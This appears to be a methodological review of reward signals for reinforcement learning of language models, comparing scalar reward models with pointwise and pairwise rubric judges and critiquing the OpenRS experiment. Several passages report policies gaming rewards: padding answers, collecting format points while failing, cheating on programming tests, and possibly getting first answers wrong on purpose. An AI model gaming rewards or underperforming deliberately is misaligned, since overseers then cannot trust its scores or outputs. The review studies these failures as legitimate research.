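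Scoring each response separately also avoids position bias between responses, which can be severe in small judges. In a September 2026 study of visual generation, a judge with 9 billion parameters gave inconsistent verdicts in 54.7% of cases when the order of the responses changed. If it had to pick a winner each time, that is slightly worse than random guessing, which implies that position decided many of its verdicts. The study tested images and video, so its result is weak evidence of how often a large text judge would be inconsistent.

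Pointwise scoring can take more judge calls than comparing, even though its calls grow only in proportion to group size. The science rubrics that Xie and colleagues used have 7.5 criteria on average, so judging each criterion separately takes about 60 calls for eight rollouts. A round-robin in both orders takes 56, and comparing against an anchor takes 14. With sixteen rollouts, scoring takes 120 calls and the round-robin takes 240. The anchor takes 30, because its calls also grow in proportion to group size.

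Pointwise judging is easier to do with less computation, however. Yazdani and colleagues used their difficulty estimates to pick the most informative criteria for each group. Policies trained on half of the criteria, chosen this way, scored within 0.1 points of policies trained ordinarily on the full rubric, and each training step was about a quarter shorter.

Xie and colleagues used a much smaller judge. They fed a 1.7-billion-parameter model a prompt, a response and one criterion, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict GPT-4o's verdict from the model's internal activations. The probe writes no text. Using it as the reward raised a policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. With an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts, the score reached 0.594 and judging took 10.7 times as long. GPT-4o also graded the final policies, which may have favoured the probe.

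### Learning scores from preferences

People often find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to mark every criterion, so developers have far more preference data than criterion labels. Pairwise preferences can also train a pointwise judge, as in Rubric-ARROW, so having more of them isn't a reason to use a pairwise judge during training.

A judge that scores one response at a time can be trained on pairwise preferences, because a preference shows which of two scores should be higher without specifying either score. Scalar reward models are trained the same way. The trained judge still applies its criteria to each response separately, so it doesn't need a second response for comparison or a repeat run with the responses in the opposite order.

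Pointwise scores can also reproduce preferences well. Xie and colleagues used their probe's scores to rank pairs of responses that GPT-4o had scored differently. The rankings matched GPT-4o's on 92.4% of pairs from one dataset and 88.8% from another. The better of two pairwise models trained on OpenRubrics data matched GPT-4o on 57.5% and 67.0%, even after Xie and colleagues excluded outputs that a program couldn't read. The probe had a large advantage because it had learned from GPT-4o's labels on other prompts in the same datasets, so the result doesn't show that scoring recovers an ordering better than comparison does.

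### Agreement across prompts and within them

Developers often choose a judge by how well its scores agree with trusted scores over a large set of responses. This agreement can be high even if the judge can't rank the responses to any single prompt. Suppose half of the prompts are easy, with true scores around 9, and half are hard, with true scores around 3, and the true scores within each prompt have a standard deviation of 0.5. A judge that scored responses around 9 on easy prompts and around 3 on hard ones, with random variation of the same size within each prompt, would have a correlation of 0.97 with the true scores. GRPO subtracts the mean score of each prompt's group of responses, which removes the difference between easy and hard prompts and leaves only the judge's random variation.

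In best-of-n selection, a judge scores n responses to a prompt and the highest-scoring one is kept. A March 2026 study of this method found high overall agreement but a weak signal within each prompt. A pairwise judge has to rank responses to the same prompt, so a benchmark of pairs at least tests the right skill.

Even accuracy on individual criteria is an unreliable guide. Xie and colleagues trained policies with probes of different sizes but kept the rest of the setup the same. The agreement column reports macro-F1, which weights satisfied and unsatisfied criteria equally.

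| Size of probe model | Agreement with GPT-4o's labels | Score of trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |

Beyond 1.7 billion parameters, probes became more accurate but trained weaker policies. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave more rewards near the ends of the scale, so rewards varied less within a group. This resembles discriminative collapse, but counting ties wouldn't detect it, because probabilities such as 0.991 and 0.993 aren't equal.

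Scores can usefully separate responses to the same prompt when the responses differ enough. In the ShanghaiTech study, Zhang and colleagues had judges read the full rubric and give each response a single mark out of 100. Choosing the best of four responses beat taking one response by 7.8 points on average, and choosing the best of 40 beat it by 17.2. Those responses came from policies that were not trained further during the experiment. Rollouts late in a training run are probably much more alike, and OpenRS's rising tie rate suggests that they become hard to rank even for a large judge that sees them side by side.

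## What must a comparison of reward signals hold fixed?

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of responses poorly predicts how good a policy it will train, so the only sure way to compare two reward signals is to train a policy with each. But a developer who replaces a scalar reward model with a rubric-based pairwise judge usually changes about ten things at once, and if the second policy is better, any of those changes could be the reason.

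Comparing a model before and after a training stage isolates even less, because everything in the stage changes together. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tracks how often models invent references at different stages of post-training. It does not conclude that preference training caused the changes, since that "requires an assumption the design does not test". Attributing the gains from Rufus-Air's final stage to its reward model would require a similar assumption.

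### What changes along with the reward

The most obvious difference is the size of the scoring model. OpenRS's largest judge, for example, is far bigger than the best scalar model it competed with. A larger model has more factual knowledge and detects more errors, so a policy trained with it could improve even if comparisons and criteria contributed nothing. Building both rewards from the same base model removes this confound, but their training data can still differ. A scalar model may have been trained on preference pairs that resemble the test prompts, an advantage that an unmodified judge lacks. *Poolwise* (2026), a study of reward models, controls both factors in one comparison by fine-tuning the same small Qwen3 models on the same 6,667 preference pairs. It also gives its two main training objectives an equal number of trials to find good settings.

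Rubric criteria can give a judge information that a scalar reward model never receives. If a rubric for a medical question states the correct dose, for example, the judge can check the response against it. A fair test would include the same facts in the input to both. Criteria can also help for reasons unrelated to their content. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a reward for correct format alone can improve performance in mathematics. An extra arm that uses a format-only rubric, or a rubric from a different prompt, would show how much of a gain depends on the content of the criteria.

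Moving from scoring to comparing changes how often the judge evaluates each response. In a round-robin of eight rollouts, with each pair judged in both orders, each rollout appears in 14 calls, while a pointwise judge may score it only once. If the errors are independent, averaging 14 judgments cuts the noise to 27% of that in a single judgment, so repetition alone could produce the gain. The pairwise judge should therefore be compared with a pointwise judge that scores each rollout 14 times.

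The wording of the judge's prompt matters too. In the ShanghaiTech study of pointwise judges, Zhang and colleagues changed only whether the judge wrote its critique before or after its verdict. With a 3-billion-parameter judge and a small policy, putting the verdict first raised the policy's score on one science test from 0.302 to 0.346. If a comparison prompt and a scoring prompt differ in this order, the order alone could therefore produce a gap of about four points.

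OpenRS also adds pass/fail checks to the judge's score. If the scalar arm lacks them, the policy trained with the judge may keep to word limits better for a reason unrelated to the judge. Adding the same points to both rewards doesn't solve this, because a check worth +1 or −1 outweighs most gaps between judge scores on a scale from −2 to 2, but not a five-point gap between scalar scores. A gate that ranks every failing response below every passing one works on any scale. Multiplying a failing response's reward by zero doesn't guarantee that ranking, because scalar scores can be negative. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, also recommends gates, because when good formatting earned points by itself, the model collected them while failing the problem.

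The scale of the reward determines how strongly the KL penalty restrains the policy. Suppose that, within a group, scalar scores have a standard deviation of 2 and win rates have a standard deviation of 0.3. If training subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, a β of 0.1 restrains the scalar arm far less than the win-rate arm. The scalar arm would need a β of about 0.67 for the same balance between reward and penalty. A developer can rescale both rewards to the same standard deviation or try several values of β in each arm.

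Rescaling the reward can also have no effect. In an experiment in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), every GRPO step that changed the policy had a gradient norm between 2 and 38, which the program clipped to 1. A larger reward couldn't produce a larger update, so a bonus mattered only if it changed the relative advantages of the rollouts. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), on training search agents, set its bonus without looking at evaluation scores, to avoid favouring a hoped-for result. It applied several weights to saved responses, counted how often each weight reversed the order of two responses, and chose one weight for all the arms with a single combined reward.

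Many training programs discard groups in which every rollout has the same reward. A judge produces more such groups than a scalar model does, so the two arms of the comparison train on different prompts. How often a judge ties depends on how a program reads its output. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, a project on producing preference data, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found that the same judge tied on 14.7% of pairs when it wrote whole-number marks and on none when a program averaged the possible marks, weighted by their probabilities.

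Prompt selection alone can improve a policy. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, trained small models on mathematics problems that the models were predicted to solve about half the time. This raised accuracy by 1.7 points for one model and 0.8 for another, at equal numbers of generated tokens. Random selection from the same candidate problems did not reproduce the gain. A developer can turn filtering off in both arms, or record the prompts that one arm keeps and train the other on them, so that gains from filtering are not attributed to a better reward.

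Response length is harder to control because the reward affects it. If the training judge and the evaluator both favor long answers, the policy can raise its win rate by writing longer answers. Padding can also come from how a reward weights its parts. In *Procedure without Judgment* (2026), a small model had to name the smallest sufficient set of features, and a program could mark its answers without error. The first reward gave brevity too little weight. Within 25 steps, the average number of surplus features rose from 0.5 to 2.0 and the share of answers naming exactly the minimal set fell from 58% to 33%, while the reward went up.

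Adjusting win rates for length removes part of this effect, but it may also remove real improvement when a good answer needs more words, so both the raw and adjusted rates are worth reporting. Correcting for length during training can also affect the comparison. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which studies DPO and similar methods, reports that such a correction did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

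When the training judge and the evaluator come from the same model family, their shared biases can raise a policy's score without improving the policy. In the ShanghaiTech study, Zhang and colleagues graded every policy with gpt-oss-120b. With true-or-false verdicts, the smaller policy scored 1.2 to 3.2 points higher on the four tests when trained with gpt-oss-20b as the judge than with a Qwen judge. The larger training judge, gpt-oss-20b, may be better, but it also comes from the evaluator's family. This is less of a concern in the study's comparisons of verdict formats, because each used the same judge for both formats. Comparisons between judges need an evaluator from another family, and preferably human evaluators as well.

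### Designs that separate the factors

The simplest design changes only the reward and holds everything else fixed. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained policies on identical programming tasks with the same seeds and compute, changing only the tests used to compute the reward. One arm used the tasks' original tests, which accept some wrong programs. Jia and colleagues compared three rewards in a similar way for OpenRS. A developer can use this design to decide whether to switch rewards, but if the new reward differs in size, criteria and format, the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

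Using the same settings for every arm can favour the arm they were originally chosen for. Ordinary GRPO came within half a point of Singh and colleagues' prompt-selection method when they doubled its initial learning rate, so better tuning of the baseline could have produced much of the same gain. Each arm should get the same amount of tuning, on prompts that are not in the final test.

It also helps to include an arm that keeps the new procedure but drops the new reward. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), a model answers a question, faces a challenge to its answer and then gives a final one. Correcting a flawed first answer earns reward, so the policy could gain by getting the first answer wrong on purpose. First answers became more accurate during training, but they also did so in the arm that had the challenge without the reward, so the improvement does not show what the reward did.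 The arms differed more usefully in copying, with the final answer repeating the challenger's 69% of the time in the unrewarded arm and about 40% of the time in the arms whose reward depended on the verdict.

A ladder is a series of experiments that changes one factor per step. It might start with a scalar reward model, replace it with a judge that has the same base model, add criteria, show the responses in pairs, and finally add the checks. Comparing each of the five arms with the one before it gives four effects, but the size of each effect can depend on the order of the steps.

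The two-by-two design below shows why, using invented scores. The same judge model supplies all four rewards, and each score is the quality of the policy trained with that reward.

| | No criteria | Criteria | Gain from criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 60 | 62 | 2 |
| Pairwise | 61 | 66 | 5 |
| Gain from pairwise format | 1 | 4 | |

Criteria add 2 points in the pointwise format and 5 in the pairwise format, an average of 3.5. The pairwise format adds 1 point without criteria and 4 with them, an average of 2.5. Criteria add 3 more points in the pairwise format than in the pointwise format, a difference statisticians call an interaction. A step-by-step comparison that added criteria first would attribute 2 points to them and 4 to the format. One that changed the format first would attribute 5 points to criteria and 1 to the format. Both describe the steps correctly, but neither isolates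 the effect of criteria, because that effect depends on the format.

An interaction is harder to measure than an average effect. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, one run per cell gives each average effect a standard error of 1 point and the interaction a standard error of 2 points. The invented 3-point interaction could easily be due to chance. Four runs per cell, or 16 in all, would halve both standard errors.

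Interactions between a reward signal and other training settings can reverse the result of a comparison. *hacktrace* (2026) compares two penalties for cheating on programming tasks, each based on a different detector. At a low penalty weight, the penalty that punished cheating more heavily was followed by more cheating than the other, which the paper leaves unexplained. At a weight of 10, the same penalty led to less cheating (0.3% against 1.2%). At the low weight, a cheating solution still received a reward of at least 0.56, against about −0.08 for a failed one. Cheating therefore remained the most rewarding choice on problems whose visible tests no honest solution could pass, so neither penalty did much to discourage it there.

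A developer can separate the effect of using win rates as rewards from the effect of judging responses together by converting one model's scores into win rates. The four rollouts from the first GRPO example scored 9, 7, 7 and 1. Counting how many of the others each one outscores, with half a win for a tie, gives win rates of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The advantages change from +1, +0.33, +0.33 and −1.67 to +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Both sets of advantages come from the same judgements, so any difference between the trained policies must come from the conversion. Wang and colleagues ran a test of this kind for Pref-GRPO. To show that seeing two responses together helps, a pairwise judge must outperform the converted scores as well as the raw ones.

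All these designs still depend on the final evaluation. One way to detect over-optimisation is to have a stronger "gold" judge, withheld from training, grade versions of the policy saved throughout a run. Gao and colleagues defined their gold model's scores as the truth in their experiments, but a withheld judge can be wrong and may share the training judge's blind spots, so human raters should check a sample of its verdicts. Researchers have since used gold judges to study policies trained by language-model judges.

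### Equal steps, equal compute or equal distance

Even a well-designed comparison must specify when to compare the two policies. Stopping both after the same number of updates shows which reward improves the policy more per update, but ignores differences in computation. A judge may use far more computation than a scalar model, and the scalar arm could have used the difference for further training or larger groups.

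Singh and colleagues show how much this choice can matter. They tested a reward that estimates the value of each part of a solution by generating several continuations from it and counting how many reach the right answer. These continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens. The table shows the trained policy's accuracy relative to ordinary GRPO.

| What the two arms had in common | Difference (points) |
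|---|---|
| Number of updates | +1.5 |
| Training time | −7.8 |
| Generated tokens | −14.3 |

With the same number of tokens, ordinary GRPO made 584 updates and the other method made 50. The gap was smaller at equal training time because a computer can generate continuations in large batches and doesn't have to train on them. The tasks had checkable answers and no judge, but a judge would add similar overhead because the system generates the judge's reasoning to produce the reward and never trains the policy on it. If the judge is much larger than the policy, each of its tokens also takes more compute, so time on the same hardware is a fairer measure than a token count. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that several headline gaps between trained models and their starting points shrank in reproductions with matched budgets.

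Comparing methods at equal compute can also mislead if the budget runs out while the slower method is still improving. A developer who plans to train until progress stops cares more about the highest performance that training on each reward can produce.

Matching by distance from the starting policy goes back to Gao and colleagues' 2022 gold-reward curves, which use d, the square root of the KL divergence, in place of training steps. Suppose two rewards share the curve R(d) = d(1 − 0.25 log d), but one moves the policy twice as far in the same number of steps. When the slower policy is at d = 5, it scores 3.0, and the faster one, at d = 10, scores 4.2. Later, the slower policy scores 5.0 at d = 20, while the faster one scores 3.1 at d = 40. The two rewards are equally good at any given distance, but a developer who compared them only at the earlier step would conclude that the faster one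 was better, and one who compared them only at the later step would conclude that it was worse.

Singh and colleagues saw something similar when they varied the weight of their reward in a separate set of runs with equal numbers of updates. At low weights, the policy's accuracy stayed within 3 points of ordinary GRPO. At a high weight, it fell 12.4 points behind, and the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy was about 30 times that of the low-weight runs.

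Distance also has a drawback, because harmless changes in style increase KL divergence just as harmful ones do. A reward that teaches the policy a new layout might therefore look inefficient by this measure. The exact shape of the curve is also uncertain. The 2024 study of DPO and similar methods found that Gao and colleagues' formula fitted GPT-4-judged win rates well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted them about equally well. It is therefore safest to report the scores of several saved policies from each arm, with the steps, compute and distance for each.

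### How many runs are enough?

Two runs with the same settings can produce different policies, because sampling and the order of the prompts involve chance. Let σ be the standard deviation between such runs and δ the difference that a developer wants to detect. The number of runs needed in each arm is about

n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

where 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With σ = 1 point and δ = 2 points, n is 3.9, so about four runs per arm will do. Because the developer also has to estimate σ from those few runs, five or six would be safer. Halving the difference to 1 point raises the requirement to about 16.

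Few experiments on rewards have that many runs, and σ is often larger than 1 point. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changing only the training seed, which fixes the random choices, moved a score by 1.3 to 2.8 points. The effect of adding a term to the reward fell within that range. In the ShanghaiTech study, ratings scored 0.400 on one test and true-or-false verdicts scored 0.371, with standard deviations of 0.071 and 0.021. Confirming a gap of that size would take about 50 runs per arm.

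Giving both arms the same seeds can reduce the noise, since each pair of runs then sees the same prompts in the same order, but how much it helps varies. *hacktrace* reports that over seven pairs of runs with matched seeds, one penalty led to honest solutions 21.5% of the time and the other 16.8%, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.9 to +11.4 points. With that much variation, detecting a true difference of 4.7 points would take about 20 pairs.

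In ActiveUltraFeedback, Melikidze and colleagues found that the average scores of five DPO runs with different seeds had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, compared with 0.4 for five runs with the same seed. Runs with the same seed still varied because the hardware and software do not carry out every calculation in the same order each time. With two other training algorithms, the standard deviation across seeds rose to 1.1 and 1.5 points, so an estimate of σ from one algorithm may not suit another.

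Reporting only a selected run can exaggerate a gain. Melikidze and colleagues' two new methods for choosing response pairs raised the average score by 12.7 and 12.0 points in the main results, but by 11.4 and 10.1 in five reruns, each with a standard deviation of 0.6. The gap may come from picking the main runs from a search over settings, or from other differences between the two sets of runs.

### A better judge of pairs, a worse teacher

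ActiveUltraFeedback reports on a reward model that did well on a benchmark but badly in training. The project collects responses from 30 language models, selects two for each prompt, labels the better one and trains a policy on the labelled pairs. Melikidze and colleagues considered two sources of labels, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen judge. The Skywork model scored higher on RewardBench 2, but in early experiments, labels based on its scores led to "significant degradation of the fine-tuned models", so they used the Qwen judge.

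This finding is a reason not to choose a reward by its benchmark score, but it doesn't show that judges train better policies than scalar models. The two models differed 29-fold in size and had different training data, and the judge scored each response separately on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. Any of these differences could explain the result. Both models scored responses one at a time, so the pairwise format can't explain it. Melikidze and colleagues report the finding in one sentence, without scores or the number of runs, and their main experiments train with DPO on fixed pairs instead of sampling new rollouts.

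The main results contain a similar reversal. One method used no judge and always preferred a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's response to a 0.6-billion-parameter one's. Policies trained with DPO on these pairs improved by 13.7 points on average, more than with any other method. But a reward model trained on the same pairs gained only 10.0 points on RewardBench 2, compared with 27.8 for one trained on randomly chosen pairs. Most of the policies' lead came from AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares responses, and their performance dropped sharply when other algorithms replaced DPO. One of those algorithms, IPO, maximises a win rate against a fixed policy. A fair comparison must hold the training algorithm fixed, but the winner may be the best choice only for that algorithm.

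## What happened when a scalar reward model was replaced and the rest of training kept?

Jia and colleagues tested OpenRS by training the same policy three times on the same data and, by their account, with the same settings, changing only the reward. One run used a scalar reward model. Another used a pointwise version of OpenRS, which follows the same principles but scores each response alone. The third used the full pairwise system with its 235-billion-parameter judge. The policy is an in-house model that also has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active at a time. It had a "warm start", meaning it had already gone through some training before the experiment.

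They then tested the three policies on five public benchmarks.

| Reward | IFEval | IFScale | EQ-Bench | JudgeMark-v2 | Chinese SimpleQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 82.3 | 54.8 | 82.2 | 43.8 | 78.9 | 68.4 |
| Pointwise OpenRS | 82.7 | 56.2 | 81.6 | 49.4 | 77.2 | 69.4 |
| Pairwise OpenRS | 83.0 | 59.0 | 81.2 | 54.4 | 79.1 | 71.3 |

Pairwise OpenRS beats the scalar model by 2.9 points on average and the pointwise version by 1.9. Jia and colleagues say this supports their central claim that open-ended training needs a reward based on comparing responses criterion by criterion. But the average combines five very different tests, and most of the gain comes from one of them.

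### One benchmark supplies most of the gain

The differences between the pairwise and scalar arms add up to 14.7 points in the pairwise arm's favor. JudgeMark-v2 contributes 10.6 and IFScale 4.2, while the other three differences nearly cancel out, totaling −0.1. Without JudgeMark-v2, pairwise OpenRS's average lead over the scalar model shrinks to about one point (75.6 versus 74.6), and pointwise OpenRS falls slightly behind the scalar model, at about 74.4.

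Excluding a benchmark because it shows the largest gain would be unfair if that benchmark measured what the reward was meant to improve. Interpreting the gain therefore requires knowing what each benchmark tests.

| Benchmark | What the policy has to do | What produces the score | Pairwise minus scalar |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Follow one to three precise instructions | A program | +0.7 |
| IFScale | Fit a long list of required keywords into a report | A program | +4.2 |
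| EQ-Bench | Understand people's emotions | A program or a judge, depending on the version | −1.0 |
| JudgeMark-v2 | Mark other models' creative writing | A program, using the policy's marks | +10.6 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | Answer short factual questions | A judge with a reference answer | +0.2 |

JudgeMark-v2 reverses the usual roles. The policy acts as the judge, and a program calculates from its marks how good a judge it is. EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs* gives the formula for the first version of the test:

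score = (P + K + F + S) / 4

P and K are averages of two kinds of correlation, F measures how clearly the policy's marks separate the writers, and S is the standard deviation of the marks. The program rescales each part to between 0 and 1 before averaging.

With this formula, a policy can raise its score by spreading its marks further apart. If it doubled every mark's distance from the average, S would rise while the correlations and F stayed the same. A rise of 0.42 in S alone would add 10.6 points. Jia and colleagues report only the total, and the second version may use a different formula, so it is unclear whether the policy became more discerning or only spread its marks more widely. The score also measures how well the policy judges writing rather than how well it writes.

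The first version was also noisy. It used only 19 pieces of writing from each model, to keep costs down, and by EQ-Bench's own account its results vary somewhat between runs.

The 4.2-point gain on IFScale is easier to interpret. The benchmark asks for a business report that includes up to 500 required keywords, and a program counts how many appear. No judge's preferences can affect the score, so this gain is the experiment's best evidence that the policy got better at something. But a longer report has more room for keywords, and Jia and colleagues do not report how long the three policies' responses were.

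The 0.7-point gain on IFEval is tiny, though they also describe it as notable. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) describes the benchmark as 541 prompts with instructions from 26 classes, each checked by its own Python function. If the score is calculated per prompt, the gain is about four more prompts. The difference on Chinese SimpleQA is even smaller, at 0.2 points, but it suggests that pairwise training didn't reduce the policy's factual knowledge.

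On EQ-Bench, the scalar arm scores highest and the pairwise arm lowest. In the early versions of EQ-Bench, a model rates the emotions of characters in a dialogue, and a program compares the ratings with reference values. In the third version, a language model grades longer, free-form responses. Jia and colleagues refer only to "EQ-Bench", so it is unclear whether a judge was involved. This matters because Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* that benchmarks that rely on judges can produce confident rankings that are mostly noise unless they have tight objectives and verifiable answers. The judge in Chinese SimpleQA has much less room for error because it has reference answers.

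None of the five benchmarks, except possibly EQ-Bench, assesses the open-ended responses that OpenRS was designed to improve. Jia and colleagues collected 1,000 real questions and 1,000 real writing requests from users and had people compare pairs of responses to them, but they used these pairs to test judges. Having people compare the three trained policies' responses to the same prompts would have tested the main claim much more directly.

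### Higher entropy and a more opinionated style

During the pairwise run, Jia and colleagues tracked the policy's entropy, which measures how unpredictable its next word is. Entropy is 0.69 when the policy gives two words an even chance, and 0.06 when it gives one of them a 99% chance. It usually falls during reinforcement learning from feedback as the policy settles on what the reward favours. The policy's rollouts then vary less, which gives training fewer alternatives to compare. In this run, entropy fell at first, then rose significantly and settled at a higher level.

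Jia and colleagues connect this with a change in the policy's style. They say the policy shows "stronger subjective consciousness and richer emotional expression" than policies trained on scalar rewards, which tend to sound like neutral assistants, and takes a position where others hedge. They suggest this may be an "Aha Moment" for open-ended tasks. The term comes from work on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that began to correct its own mistakes while training on problems with checkable answers.

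Jia and colleagues' explanation is that scalar training loses information twice, first through the shortcuts the reward model learns and again when the policy collapses onto the kind of response the reward model scores highest. Checkable answers avoid the first loss in mathematics, and they argue that written principles can do something similar for open-ended tasks. But a judge is also an imperfect proxy, and the policy can still collapse onto whatever the judge rates highest.

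The published evidence for the new style consists of five requests, each with responses from the pairwise policy, the scalar policy and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Some of the differences are striking. For example, one user asked for a love letter that nobody would recognise as one. The pairwise policy's letter described a breakfast shop, a ginkgo leaf the narrator had never returned and a forgotten hair tie, without mentioning the narrator's feelings. The scalar policy's letter was recognisably a love letter, addressed to "dear you" and describing how the narrator's heart stirred at the thought of the reader.

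The contrast in opinions is weaker. Another user asked for an essay on AI in the style of Lu Xun, the Chinese satirist. The pairwise policy wrote a bleak piece in which a fortune-teller loses his customers to an app and a robot doctor ignores its patient. The scalar policy also criticized AI, comparing it with a quack remedy from one of Lu Xun's stories and calling its obedience terrifying, though it said near the end that the technology could do good in the right hands.

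Even if the difference in style is real, it may not be emergent, because the judge was instructed to reward it. The meta-rubric's criteria include empathy, vivid metaphors, memorable lines and new insights that create "Aha!" moments. By contrast, DeepSeek-R1 was rewarded for correct answers and the right format, not for reconsidering its reasoning.

A better test would be to remove those headings from the meta-rubric, train another policy and see whether the style still appears. Raters who don't know which policy produced each response could look for the style in a random sample, including responses from the starting policy, which may already have had it. They could also check versions of the policy saved during the run to see whether the style developed as entropy rose.

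The rise in entropy also has simpler possible explanations. Literary prose is less predictable than an assistant's stock phrases, so a change of style would raise entropy even if the responses were no better. Ties could also have contributed, since they became more common until about step 70 and then levelled off. If training treated ties as losses, as Writing-Zero did, more of the updates would have lowered the probability of responses the policy had just written, which tends to spread probability over the alternatives. Jia and colleagues contrast the curve with the steady fall they consider typical of this kind of training, but the entropy of their own scalar arm would be a better comparison.

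The curve also suggests that rollouts did not simply become more alike as training went on. Higher entropy suggests that their wording became more varied. The higher tie rate shows that they were harder for the judge to rank, so they may have become closer in quality.

### Five days of training

The pairwise run took 149 steps and about 123 hours. The judge alone ran on 128 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each.

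| Part of each step | Seconds | Share of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring by the judge | 1,280 | 45% |
| Generating rollouts | 931 | 33% |
| Updating the policy | 377 | 13% |
| Other | 275 | 9% |

Jia and colleagues say that OpenRS adds only a small overhead to training time compared with a scalar reward model, because the judge can score finished rollouts while the policy is still generating others. In stress tests, the judge service handled about 10,000 requests at once in its most efficient configuration.

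This claim is hard to reconcile with the breakdown above. The four parts add up to the full 47.7 minutes of a step, so the 21 minutes of scoring apparently did not overlap with anything else. Without scoring, a step would take 26 minutes, so the judge made each step up to 81% longer. A scalar model would also take time to score, but probably only a small fraction of 21 minutes, because it outputs a number without writing any reasoning. The claim may refer to a faster configuration than the main run used. The scalar arm's step time would settle this, but the published figures cover only the OpenRS run.

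If scoring with the scalar model had taken no time, the scalar arm could have completed about 270 steps in the time the pairwise arm took for 149. Using the scalar model would also have freed most of the judge's 128 processors, which account for about 15,700 processor-hours over the run. The experiment therefore can't show which reward produces the better policy for the same amount of computation.

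### Did only the reward change?

Jia and colleagues do not name the scalar reward model or give its size. Their public code doesn't identify the model either, because it has scripts, prompts and data for testing judges on benchmarks but nothing for training a policy. If they used the strongest scalar model from their own benchmark tests, which has 8 billion parameters, the judge was about 29 times as large. A weaker scalar model would have made OpenRS look even better. The choice of baseline matters a great deal because the scalar models in those tests agreed with Chinese users' preferences anywhere from 43.3% to 79.6% of the time.

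The judge and the policy have the same total and active parameter counts, so they may be versions of the same base model. A judge may favor text that resembles its own, and a closely related policy could learn that style easily. This could contribute to the change in style, but it wouldn't explain the gain on IFScale, where a program counts the keywords.

The arms may also have differed in whether they used OpenRS's pass/fail checks, which matters because IFEval and IFScale both test requirements that software can verify. Jia and colleagues call these checks optional and do not say which arms used them or how much weight they had. If only the OpenRS arms used them, the checks could explain some of the improvement in instruction following. The tiny gain on IFEval suggests that they didn't contribute much, although a policy that already scores 82.3 has less room to improve there than on IFScale.

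Tie filtering probably gave the arms different training prompts. Jia and colleagues say they typically drop a prompt when too many of its rollouts tie with the anchor, but they do not give the threshold. The same filter would remove almost nothing from the scalar arm, while the pairwise arm may have learned mostly from prompts whose rollouts were easy to tell apart.

The training algorithm may have differed as well. The pairwise arm used an adapted version of BRPO, which relies on an anchor. Scalar scores don't need one, so the scalar arm may have used ordinary GRPO. If so, the experiment changed both the reward and the training algorithm.

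Each arm appears to have had only one run, and the results have no error bars. If the average over the five benchmarks varied between identical runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the gap between two arms would have a standard deviation of 2.8 points, nearly as large as the 2.9-point gain. If the average varied by only half a point, the gap would have a standard deviation of 0.7 points and the gain would be convincing. Repeating the experiment at this scale would be slow, since four pairwise runs in a row would take about 20 days on the same hardware. A smaller policy would make repeated runs practical, but the results might not carry over to a large one.

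Jia and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They maintain that the experiment isolates the reward signal, but note that it covers only one policy. They leave other model sizes, languages and production settings to future work. They also say that the gains from OpenRS are limited to what its unmodified judge can reliably verify, and that larger studies are needed to establish whether rewards of this kind can reliably produce "Aha Moments" in open-ended tasks.

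## Does the gain come from comparing, from the criteria or from the judge model?

The full OpenRS system compares responses side by side, applies written criteria and uses a very large judge model. Any of these could explain why its policy scored 2.9 points higher than the one trained on a scalar reward model. Several other experiments change only one or two of these factors at a time.

Switching from pointwise scoring to pairwise comparison makes two changes. The judge reads two responses in one call, and the reward often depends only on which one is better. Converting a pointwise model's scores into win rates makes only the second change.

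### Turning scores into win rates

Wang and colleagues' Pref-GRPO paper tested this on the image generator FLUX.1-dev, using the same 5,000 prompts and groups of eight images in all three arms. The first arm rewarded each image with its score from UnifiedReward, a pointwise reward model. The second converted the same scores into win rates. The third used win rates from a different model, UnifiedReward-Think, which compared the images two at a time.

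UniGenBench, the main test, has 600 prompts, and a language model checks whether each image meets specific requirements. GenEval is an older test of whether details such as counts, colours and positions match the prompt. The last column is UnifiedReward's average score for the trained generator's images.

| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.3 | 62.9 | 3.04 |
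| Pointwise scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 3.14 |
| Win rates from the same scores | 64.3 | 68.1 | 3.20 |
| Win rates from the pairwise model | 69.5 | 70.5 | 3.26 |

The conversion accounts for 0.7 of the 5.8 points between pointwise scores and the full method on UniGenBench, and for about 0.9 of the 3.3 points on GenEval. The rest came with the pairwise model, UnifiedReward-Think, which may simply be a better model than UnifiedReward. Another possible cause is that it assesses each image seven times, once against every other image in the group, while UnifiedReward scores each image once. The largest improvements over pointwise scores were in rendering written text (from 34.4 to 47.1) and in logical reasoning (from 32.1 to 44.1). Both require close checking, which a more capable model could do better even if it looked at one image at a time.

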